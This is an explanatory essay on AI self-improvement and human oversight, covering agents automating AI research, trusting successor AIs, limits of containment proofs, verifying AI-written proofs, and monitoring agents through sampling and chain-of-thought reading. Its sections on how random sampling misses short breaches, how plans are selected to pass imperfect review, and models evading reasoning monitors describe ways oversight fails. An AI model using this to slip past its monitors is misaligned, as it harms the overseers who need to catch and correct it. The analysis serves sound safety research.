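Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and because they had already answered the question in their own way, they might have marked an unfamiliar approach harshly. However, the agent's own AI reviewer never accepted a draft either, and when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared. AI reviewers might also offer a remedy, since one that reliably recognises good research could be used to train an agent to produce it.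 This experiment can't show whether the reviewers had that skill, because they saw only bad papers and might have rejected good ones too.

A laboratory that runs a thousand experiments must also rely on its agents to report which ones worked. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data, and saw them drop attractive claims when the evidence went against them. But one of the graders complained that heavy hedging in the writing often obscured what the agent had done and found.

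Agents do best when they have a single number to improve. The company Prime Intellect ran a contest in which agents tried to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The company cut the agents off from the internet so they couldn't copy earlier entries. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the other models, but none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Cunningham and colleagues report a similar pattern in the companies' own tests, where models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem but fail most complex debugging problems.

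It is unclear how much this weakness matters for a takeoff. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the progress at leading companies comes from open-ended research and how much from raising well-defined scores. If most of that progress comes from thousands of small optimisations, agents with poor judgement could still speed it up a lot, at least until the easy optimisations ran out.

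Anthropic's evidence on judgement is more favourable. Favaro and Clark compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The comparison does measure research quality, but it doesn't contradict the failed papers, because an agent can choose well between two next steps and still not notice on the fourth day that the whole project needs to start again.

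### Do people still control every stage?

El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) gives the sceptical case as of November 2025. No system had shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement. Experiments designed to produce it made modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. Humans had devised every major advance in model design since 2023. The paper quotes a review by McKenzie and colleagues, which concluded that "the relevant degrees of freedom are controlled by humans at every stage".

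He also argues that returns on research are falling. Between 2021 and 2025, the yearly gain on MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6, while annual spending on research rose roughly fivefold. This is weak evidence, because a model that already scores 90% can't gain another 16 points, however much it improves.

The claim about control was stronger, but by mid-2026 "every stage" was no longer accurate. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Post-training is the stage after the main training, in which developers shape how a model behaves. OpenAI says this saved its researchers several weeks, although Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document on the models' safety and abilities doesn't mention it. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic said people made less than 10% of the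 decisions about the direction of work, and that Claude could handle the incremental research between major changes of approach. Anthropic added that full self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor without human help, had not happened but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

A narrower version of the sceptical claim has held up, namely that AI has not yet replaced human judgement in directing research. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up only a tiny part of what its agents write. According to R&D World, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't make fully automated AI research possible. When Kirgis and colleagues put agents in charge of whole projects, the agents failed at this kind of judgement.

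Research could speed up a lot even if people keep control over its aims. If people spend one day of each three-month round deciding what to do next, and AI cuts the rest of the round to six days, the round takes a week and people still choose its direction. They limit the pace only if their share of the work takes a long time and they insist on doing it properly.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

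Google DeepMind has given two accounts that seem hard to reconcile. One is in its model card for Gemini 4 Argon. As the forecasting company FutureSearch notes, the card lists two of DeepMind's warning thresholds as not reached, one for automating AI research and one for accelerating it.

The other account comes from the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that AI was helping researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu didn't claim that the self-improvement ran by itself.

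Both accounts can be true, since AI can be a major factor in progress without making it faster than before. Suppose this year's problems take 30% more work than last year's, and AI makes researchers 30% more productive. Capabilities then rise at the same rate as last year, but would have risen more slowly without AI. AI could also be speeding up research, but by too little to cross the threshold.

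Google released four versions of Gemini 4, including Argon, between 13 October and 18 November, and Kavukcuoglu gave self-improvement much of the credit. He heads the laboratory and was judging its own products, so a measurement of how much faster the research went would be better evidence. FutureSearch estimates about a 30% chance that DeepMind will report crossing one of its thresholds by late 2027.

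The four versions released in five weeks offered different trade-offs between speed and depth. There is no evidence that each one built the next, so they also don't count as four rounds of self-improvement.

### Forecasts of self-improvement

Forecasts of AI self-improvement vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues report that in August 2025 METR asked how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20%, and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predicting world events, said 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts could all be sound, because an AI could build its successor without tripling the pace of growth.

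Kirgis and colleagues ran a small test of such judgements by surveying twelve of their collaborators before the experiment. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of writing an acceptable paper, which is consistent with the two rejections, and a 60% chance of finding something that interested the human researchers, which they did. But nine of the eleven who described likely failures expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, which did not happen. Forecasters who expect broken code to slow AI research may therefore underestimate its progress, while doubts about the agents' judgement have more support.

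### What would show a self-sustaining loop

*Automating AI Research* (2026), from Clark's newsletter Import AI, cites METR's estimates of how long a task can be, measured by the time it takes a skilled human, before a model fails at it half of the time. The best models managed about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025. The yearly multiples are 8, 10 and 9, so growth was extremely fast and roughly exponential, but the growth rate didn't clearly increase.

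Companies were also adding people and chips over the same years. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year, and that staff at the leading companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. Growth like that could produce steady exponential progress even if AI contributed nothing to research. If progress sped up while spending also grew faster, AI's contribution would be just as unclear.

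The measurements may also become less reliable just when they matter most. One of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol was 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours, or from about two days to more than five years of full-time work. With a range that wide, an acceleration could begin without anyone noticing. METR said it didn't regard any of its numbers for the model as robust.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. In the growth equation, this requires r above 1. Detecting it would mean measuring how much each gain in capability adds to research when everything else stays the same. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are one point apart on the capabilities index, so by the 15% threshold, the loop would sustain itself if switching from the older model to the newer one made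 Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

A company could test this by giving each model to a random half of its research teams, with equal staff and chips for every team. It would have to compare how much the teams' discoveries improved AI training, since counting lines of code would not measure that. Research depends a good deal on luck, so a 15% difference might take many teams or many months to detect, and the next model could arrive before the trial ended.

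Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, draw a distinction that suggests a cheaper test. They separate an AI system from its "improver", the process that proposes, tests and selects changes to it. A fixed improver can produce better and better systems without getting any better at improving them. To check whether the improver is getting better, a laboratory could ask successive generations of AI to improve the same starting model with the same budget and no human help. If three generations each raised the model's score by 10 points, the improver would have stayed the same, whereas gains of 10, 13 and 18 points would show that it was getting better. The result would still come from only one task, and an overseer would also want to know whether the generations were a week or a year apart.

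Outsiders can't do the full calculation yet. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for their own research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, but it gave no starting figure, so the share could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.3% to 30%.

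## 2013 to 2026: can people predict or check a mind stronger than their own?

Even if a company published every figure on the pace of its research, an overseer would still have to check a system that might be better at the work than she is. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) asks "how can we control something that we can neither understand nor predict?" But an overseer who can't predict a system's next action may still know roughly what the outcome will be. She can also check some answers she could never have found herself.

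### Predicting the winner but not the moves

IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article in an online reference work on AI safety, explains why nobody could have predicted Deep Blue's moves. If you knew where it would move in every position, you could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers played much worse than Kasparov, so they could not have known its moves without running it, but they could be confident that it would beat almost anyone.

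Arbital's companion article, *Vingean uncertainty*, names this state of mind after Vinge, who had argued that forecasts break down once a stronger mind arrives. As a player gets stronger, people become more sure of the result even though they are less sure of its next move.

Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will play, so you give each a 5% chance. If a program that picks one of the 20 at random took its place, your forecast of the next move would be the same, but your forecast of who will win would be very different. You would also read an apparent blunder differently. From the random program it is probably a real blunder, but from Deep Blue it is a reason to worry, because the move probably has a strength you missed.

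To predict that Deep Blue will win, you have to know that it is trying to win. Its programmers knew this because they had written the rule it used to compare positions. If they had reversed the rule so that it tried just as hard to lose, its moves would have been no easier to predict, but you should have predicted a loss.

Today's AI systems acquire their goals in training, and nobody writes those goals line by line. Aguirre describes the result as an enormous set of numbers that people cannot read. Arbital suggests inferring a goal from past results if one short description fits them all, but several may fit. Suppose a customer wins one game in ten against a commercial chess program. The program's goal may be to win, with occasional mistakes, or it may be to keep her subscribed. The two goals could lead to very different behaviour when she tries to cancel.

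People can sometimes predict a system's methods without knowing its goal. If explorers found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, they could guess that it moved electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Most goals are easier to achieve with more money and computing power, so an overseer can expect a system with unknown goals to seek both. She would then know what to guard, but not how the system might try to get it.

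Arbital makes one exception, for simple, closed domains. No mind can beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses, because people already know how to play it perfectly. Overseers could therefore keep a strong system predictable by giving it very few possible actions, but they would lose most of what it could do for them.

### Trusting a successor

An AI that builds a better AI is in the same position as Deep Blue's programmers. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) modelled agents that approve the construction of similar agents, which approve others in turn, like repeating tiles on a floor. They asked whether an agent could have good reason to approve a successor whose actions it couldn't predict.

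*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) compares a military drone with an artificial general that runs a whole war. Engineers might verify that the drone obeys its rules of engagement. They could not list what the general would do in every situation, and neither could an AI that had built the general to be smarter than itself. The builder has to reason about the general's methods and aims instead. The paper calls this reasoning "Vingean reflection".

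An agent that relies on formal proof can't justify trusting a successor on the grounds that both reason the same way, because it can't prove that its own reasoning is sound. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove the sentence "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can already prove P. Now let P be "0 = 1". A system that could prove all its own proofs reliable could prove that sentence for 0 = 1, and could therefore prove 0 = 1, so only an inconsistent system can prove that all its own proofs are reliable.

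*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* explains that an agent can therefore prove another agent trustworthy only if the other agent's system of reasoning is strictly weaker. A successor with weaker axioms might still think faster and find more proofs. But if every generation has to give up some axioms, a long line of successors will run short of them.

Real agents may not need formal proof. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises a paper on the problem in which Fallenstein and Soares concede that real systems are unlikely to rely entirely on such proof. Löb's theorem does not apply in the same way to agents that reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch proofs that some of these agents would not choose to rewrite themselves. In the simplest case, the agent chooses all its future behaviour in one calculation,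 so it never has to trust a later self. Another proof assumes that the agent already believes its own decisions are good, an assumption that Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable". They say such theorems are a long way from giving practical advice.

An AI could settle for high confidence, as people do, but small risks accumulate over generations. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing on its goals intact, the chance that they survived twenty generations would be about 82%. At 99.9% it would be about 98%. People could examine the first successor themselves, but in a hard takeoff they would probably have to rely on the AIs to check most of the later ones.

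### What the impossibility proofs rule out

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that nobody can write a program that reliably predicts whether a superintelligence will harm people. Their mathematical proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever.

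Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program, H, existed, someone could use it to write another program, D. D would take a program's text as input, use H to predict whether that program stops when given its own text, and then do the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist.

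Alfonseca and colleagues turn a question about harm into a question about stopping:

1. Take any program T and any input.
2. Write a new program that runs T on that input, sealed off from the world, and then harms people if T finishes.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T stops.
4. So a checker that could recognise every harmful program could also solve the halting problem.
5. Nothing can solve the halting problem, so there is no such checker.

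Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Alfonseca and colleagues infer from this that we might not even be able to tell whether a machine was superintelligent.

The proof shows that every checker fails on some program, which may be a different program for each checker. Some programs are easy to judge, and one that prints "hello" and stops is obviously harmless. A practical checker can also answer "don't know", and an overseer could run only the programs that pass. She would reject some harmless programs, but Turing's theorem would not prevent her from being right about the ones she ran.

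Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but say that a superintelligence must be able to run any program and take in the state of the world. Yet we can still prove some things about a system that runs arbitrary programs. For example, a system could accept any program, run it for at most a million steps and then print a single digit. We can't say in general which digit it will print without running it, but we can prove that it will stop and print only one digit. Engineers have similarly proved that programs running on seL4, a small operating system, cannot write to memory they have no permission to change.

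The paper's own example, the "busy beaver", now weakens its argument. A busy beaver is a tiny program that does as much as possible before stopping, and no general method can identify them all. The best five-state program known in 2016 ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had managed to prove that about 40 others of the same size never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of those cases and confirmed, with a computer-checked proof, that the record holder was the best. Adding one state makes the problem far harder, since the six-state record in 2010 already ran for more than 10^36,534 steps. Overseers therefore have good reason to ask for programs designed to be easy to check.

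A self-improving system could be one of them. Nada Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that a program should be allowed to make only those changes to itself that come with a proof. If every change provably preserves some property, the property survives any number of changes, however fast they come. This would deal with opacity of pace much better than a counter that calls the programmers, because the proof checker could keep up with the changes. But somebody would first have to state the property, and most leading AI systems are huge neural networks that nobody designed for such proofs.

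The hard part of proving an AI safe is defining the property to prove. The containment proof treats harm as a single labelled command and assumes that somebody has already written perfect safety rules in a precise language. A real AI produces advice, designs and code, none of which comes labelled as harmful or safe. We could prove that a system prints only a digit and still not know what will happen when a nurse uses that digit to set a dose.

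The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues for a different limit. A full explanation of a large neural network's decision would have to include billions of numbers, which nobody could follow. An explanation short enough to follow leaves things out, possibly the ones that matter. He also thinks people would be unable to understand some explanations, even accurate ones.

He is probably right about full explanations, but people often need much less. Suppose a bank's AI refuses a woman a loan and she suspects it was because of her sex. An inspector can resubmit the application with only her sex changed. If the answer changes, the inspector has evidence that sex affected the decision, without needing to understand the network. The test would fail if the AI recognised it as a test, or worked out her sex from something the inspector had left unchanged.

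### Checking an answer without understanding it

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Suppose you want two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,051. If you try the primes in order (2, 3, 5 and so on), you will succeed on the twenty-third attempt, with 83. If somebody tells you that the answer is 83 × 97, you can check it with one multiplication. The gap widens as the numbers grow. In 2020 researchers needed about 2,700 years of processor time to factor a 250-digit number, but a laptop can multiply the two factors in well under a second.

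A superintelligence could not fool a competent person about the product of 83 and 97, because the person can multiply the two numbers without knowing how the superintelligence found those factors or whether it means well.

Shurui Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a less familiar example involving Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. The smallest size for which nobody had found one was 668 by 668. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and two co-authors, working with Claude, announced one of that size. A computer can check it by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows and confirming that each pair agrees in 334 places, which takes about 149 million simple comparisons. Other mathematicians later analysed the structure of the new matrices, but the check did not depend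 on their analysis.

Such checks work because the question is exact and the answer includes the evidence needed to verify it. A plan for a pension system lacks that evidence, because a worker who joins at 25 may draw her pension at 67. A direct test therefore takes 42 years, and experts who examine the plan today have to predict wages, births and politics over that time. In an ordinary reform, they can at least correct mistakes along the way. If an AI far more capable than the experts introduced a thousand such plans in a week, they could correct mistakes in very few of them.

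An imperfect check also becomes less reliable when a strong planner searches for ways to pass it. Suppose reviewers catch 999 of every 1,000 bad plans. That would be excellent for a council that considers ten plans a year. But if an AI generated a million bad plans and kept only those the reviewers would approve, it might have about a thousand left. This could happen even if the AI didn't intend to deceive anyone, as long as it selected plans for approval. Multiplying two proposed factors to check that they give 8,051 doesn't have this weakness, because a wrong pair will never pass, however long the AI searches.

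### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Even if people can accept a result just by checking it, they need some understanding of the system to question its reasons. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people could gain such an understanding of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself.

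The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that separated the line of play it chose from lines it had considered and rejected. They then tried to teach each pattern to an earlier, weaker version, using example positions, and discarded those that could not be taught this way. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Another filter removed 27.1% of the rest because those patterns fitted human games too well to count as new. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates remained.

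Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked through puzzles based on the surviving concepts, without being told what the concepts were. Each first solved a set unaided, then saw AlphaZero's preferred moves for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
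| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two. One of them called an idea "useful" but "not natural", which suggests that his training had not prepared him for it.

The study had only four participants and no comparison group. The grandmasters may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, though top players do that anyway. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, and some of the best players alive still missed more than half after the lesson. The study does show that people can learn at least some superhuman knowledge, but we can't tell from it how much they can't learn, because the researchers deliberately chose concepts that a weaker player could learn.

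The grandmasters also had plenty of time. In 2017 AlphaZero overtook the best conventional chess program after about four hours of training. The paper on teaching them its ideas appeared eight years later, and the program they studied had not changed in the meantime.

### The proofs of 2026

In 2026 mathematicians began to face the same problem on a much larger scale. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved it in 88 hours, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). The model used about 10,000 agents, which proved that a flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it.

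According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the agents produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 740 years to read them. Nobody had to, because the result was a 166-page paper and a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs so explicitly that a small, trusted program can check every step. Liu puts the Lean version at about 230,000 lines.

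Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians had learned very little from the proof, though few thought it was wrong. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that the paper does not distinguish the important parts from the routine ones, and said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much."

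That is clear evidence that people can know a result is true long before they understand why. It is weaker evidence that the proof is beyond them, because a hurried author can make an ordinary argument unreadable. Gómez-Serrano expected the proof to help the field after "some serious re-writing". Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the same problem with Alpöge, called it badly written. He said he had rushed out his own AI-assisted paper in reply and wasn't happy with that either.

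Other AI results from that year were easier to understand. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument, and Liu says many thought it worthy of a top journal because the method was so novel. In July Alpöge, working with Claude, disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions with a single explicit formula. Others confirmed the formula with a proof checker within a day, and the mathematician Terence Tao wrote an explanation of it.

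The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can even slightly beat the standard approximate methods on many practical problems, such as dividing a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them. OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture, with a Lean version, on 6 October. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. She evidently understood enough of the proof to see what was new.

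On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, also with Lean versions, according to Aaronson's later post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The theorem concerns two formulas that look almost the same, the determinant and the permanent. For a square of four numbers with *a* and *b* above *c* and *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. A computer can find the determinant of a large square quickly, but the theorem shows that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. In early December the proofs were less than two weeks old, and it was too soon to judge what people would learn from them.

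Three days before those proofs came out, Alpöge had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had produced the proof with Claude, and it came as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note instead of a conventional paper. At five seconds a line, a person would need about twelve working years to read it.

Incomplete checking let errors into OpenAI's largest release. Its model attempted about 4,000 problems, and on 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of them came with proof code that a computer could check. That left roughly 400 for people to check by other means. Within days, according to Liu, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others. A proof checker would have rejected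 a step with the wrong sign.

Mathematicians can also use AI to check AI. Liu and his collaborators built OSVerify, a system in which one agent proposes errors in a paper and another tests whether each is real. They ran it on eleven of OpenAI's manuscripts and found mistakes in every one, although Liu does not claim that these eleven were typical. Separately, several leading models reviewed a number-theory paper for twelve rounds and found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found an error, even though it used an older model than one of the reviewers. This suggests that overseers can sometimes make up for a weaker model by organising the check well. But mathematicians could confirm the error once they knew where to look, which people reviewing a pension plan may never be able to do.

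### What a checked proof settles

When Lean accepts a proof, people can be confident that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but the paper published alongside it may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked ChatGPT to put into Lean a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The check confirmed the theorem but didn't support the submitted argument.

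Bastounis and colleagues found similar gaps in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release. One estimate in OpenAI's paper controls a function's behaviour using four extra derivatives (a measure of how smooth the function has to be). The closest result in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker, and it is proved differently. They say that the computer never checked the paper's version, but not that this version is false. Someone who learns from the paper is therefore learning an argument that partly differs from the verified proof. An AI could likewise give an overseer a valid proof that a decision was safe, along with a clear account of the decision that might still be wrong.

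They also prove that no general method can translate every mathematical text faithfully into a formal language, a task they show to be harder than the halting problem. As with containment, the proof rules out only a general method and doesn't prevent a careful reader from comparing one paper with its code.

The formal statement can also differ from what people wanted to know. Liu reports a dispute over whether the statement in OpenAI's Lean code accurately expresses the informal one. The official description of the Navier–Stokes prize problem allows an outside force in the versions that ask for a breakdown, so OpenAI could use one. But Liu says mathematicians expected that version to be much easier and were more interested in fluids with no outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge settled that case on 20 November with another heavily AI-assisted proof, which has about 600,000 lines of Lean.

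Mathematicians could see the difference because they can read the statement without reading the proof. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a few lines of Lean because Lean's users have spent years agreeing on definitions of the objects involved. Nobody has comparable definitions for what people want from a powerful AI. Suppose a developer proves that a household system will never let anyone into a home without the owner's consent. Even if the proof is flawless, the system may get the owner to sign a general permission on the first day. If the owner is a landlord, the theorem doesn't protect the tenant, because it requires only the owner's consent.

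## 2025 and 2026: what overseers could follow of what AI agents did

When nobody can prove in advance how a system will behave, people have to watch what it does. By 2025 companies were running large numbers of AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on computers with little supervision, and overseers missed a good deal of what the agents did. Sometimes people saw what an agent did but didn't recognize its significance, and sometimes nobody looked until it was too late, even though the actions would have been easy to understand.

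### More changes than people could read

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

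The total number of changes rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%. If the company had started with 100 changes a month, 11 would have had no human reviewer. By the end, 99 out of 310 a month would have had none.

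This is opacity of pace in a mild form. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, the AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review, and they drew slightly more comments. People could evidently understand these changes well enough to discuss them, but there were too many to keep up with.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that the measure misses defects, incidents and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Developers also have to notice a fault before they can reverse the change that caused it, so a company that reads less of its code may reverse fewer changes. The steady share therefore suggests that obvious failures did not become more common, but it is weak evidence about subtle ones.

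Code for AI research provides similar evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removes that gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. It was only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written changes, so these contributors' changes were already getting less review than other people's. Public code may also be a poor guide to what the leading companies do in private.

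### What a random sample catches

An overseer who can't read everything can still read a random sample. The chance that she catches a breach is

1 − (1 − *sq*)^*n*

where *s* is the share of actions she reviews, *q* is the chance that she recognises a bad action when she sees one, and *n* is the number of bad actions in the breach. The table assumes that she reviews 1% of everything:

| Bad actions in the breach | She recognises every one | She recognises one in ten |
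|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | over 99% | 39% |

Random checks usually catch long campaigns but rarely catch short ones. To have a 90% chance of catching a ten-action breach, she would need to review about 21% of all actions, even if she recognised every bad one. For a single harmful action, such as a false report to the police, requiring a person to approve every action of that kind beforehand works far better. Checks also depend on how well she understands what she reviews. As the second column of figures shows, if she recognises only one bad action in ten, a sample that would otherwise almost certainly have exposed a 500-action breach will probably miss it.

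Even the 39% may be too high, because the formula assumes that she has an independent chance of recognising each bad action. If she misses the first because she doesn't know the trick behind it, she will probably miss the other 499 for the same reason. In the extreme case, where there is a 10% chance that she knows the trick, no sample size gives her more than a 10% chance of catching the breach, and adding reviewers with the same training would not help.

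Some breaches also can't be seen in any single action. One £900 withdrawal from a pensioner's account gives a bank clerk no reason to worry, but twenty in a row would. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways its earlier tests had not captured. The company paused access and later added monitoring of whole trajectories, meaning the model's full sequence of actions. This is a sensible remedy, but somebody or something has to read the whole sequence, which brings back the problem of volume.

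### Reasons in the model's own words

A log of actions may show that an agent searched the web during a test, but not whether it was looking up a definition or trying to find the answers. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, in text that researchers call a chain of thought, and this text often includes the reason for an action. An overseer can read it, or have a second AI model read it, and sometimes learn of a plan before the agent carries it out.

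*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this a "new and fragile opportunity". Its 41 authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which rarely publish together. The opportunity is fragile because the text is more like working notes, which a model writes to help it reach an answer, than a report. If models become able to solve the same problems without notes, or if training changes how they write them, overseers lose the information, though the models may perform just as well.

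*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which reading the notes can fail:

- *Missing information*: the notes leave out what an overseer would need to predict the model's behaviour.
- *Poor legibility*: the information is there, but people and other models can't easily understand it.
- *Monitor failure*: the notes state the facts clearly, and the monitor still draws the wrong conclusion.

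A better monitor can fix the third problem and perhaps the second, but no monitor can recover information that the notes don't contain. The paper treats missing information as the most acute danger and reports that recent advances in leading models' abilities without written reasoning already cast doubt on the method's future. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to OpenAI's system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026).

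More encouragingly, *Monitorability Is Trainable* also found that developers can train models to keep their reasoning informative. The training helped in several settings, both with models whose reasoning had become less informative and with models whose reasoning was still informative. It isn't yet clear whether the improvement would survive further training, or a model actively trying to get round it.

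*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that a company that wants to base its safety case on a model's written reasoning must first find out what dangerous things the model can do without it. If the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning, monitoring that reasoning is a real safeguard. The roadmap also suggests that if the reasoning stopped being readable, developers might train a second model to translate it. An overseer would then depend on a translation she could not check by reading the original.

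### Looking inside the model

A model's account of its own reasoning can also seem sincere but be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway inside the model estimated the size of the answer while another worked out that it had to end in 5. The model correctly answered 95, but when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school, which did not match what they had found.

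This kind of work, called interpretability, tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. The same team found that when the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it had often chosen the rhyme word before starting the second line. They confirmed this by interfering with the activity that represented the planned word, which made the model end the line differently. This is stronger evidence than a model's own account of itself, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect.

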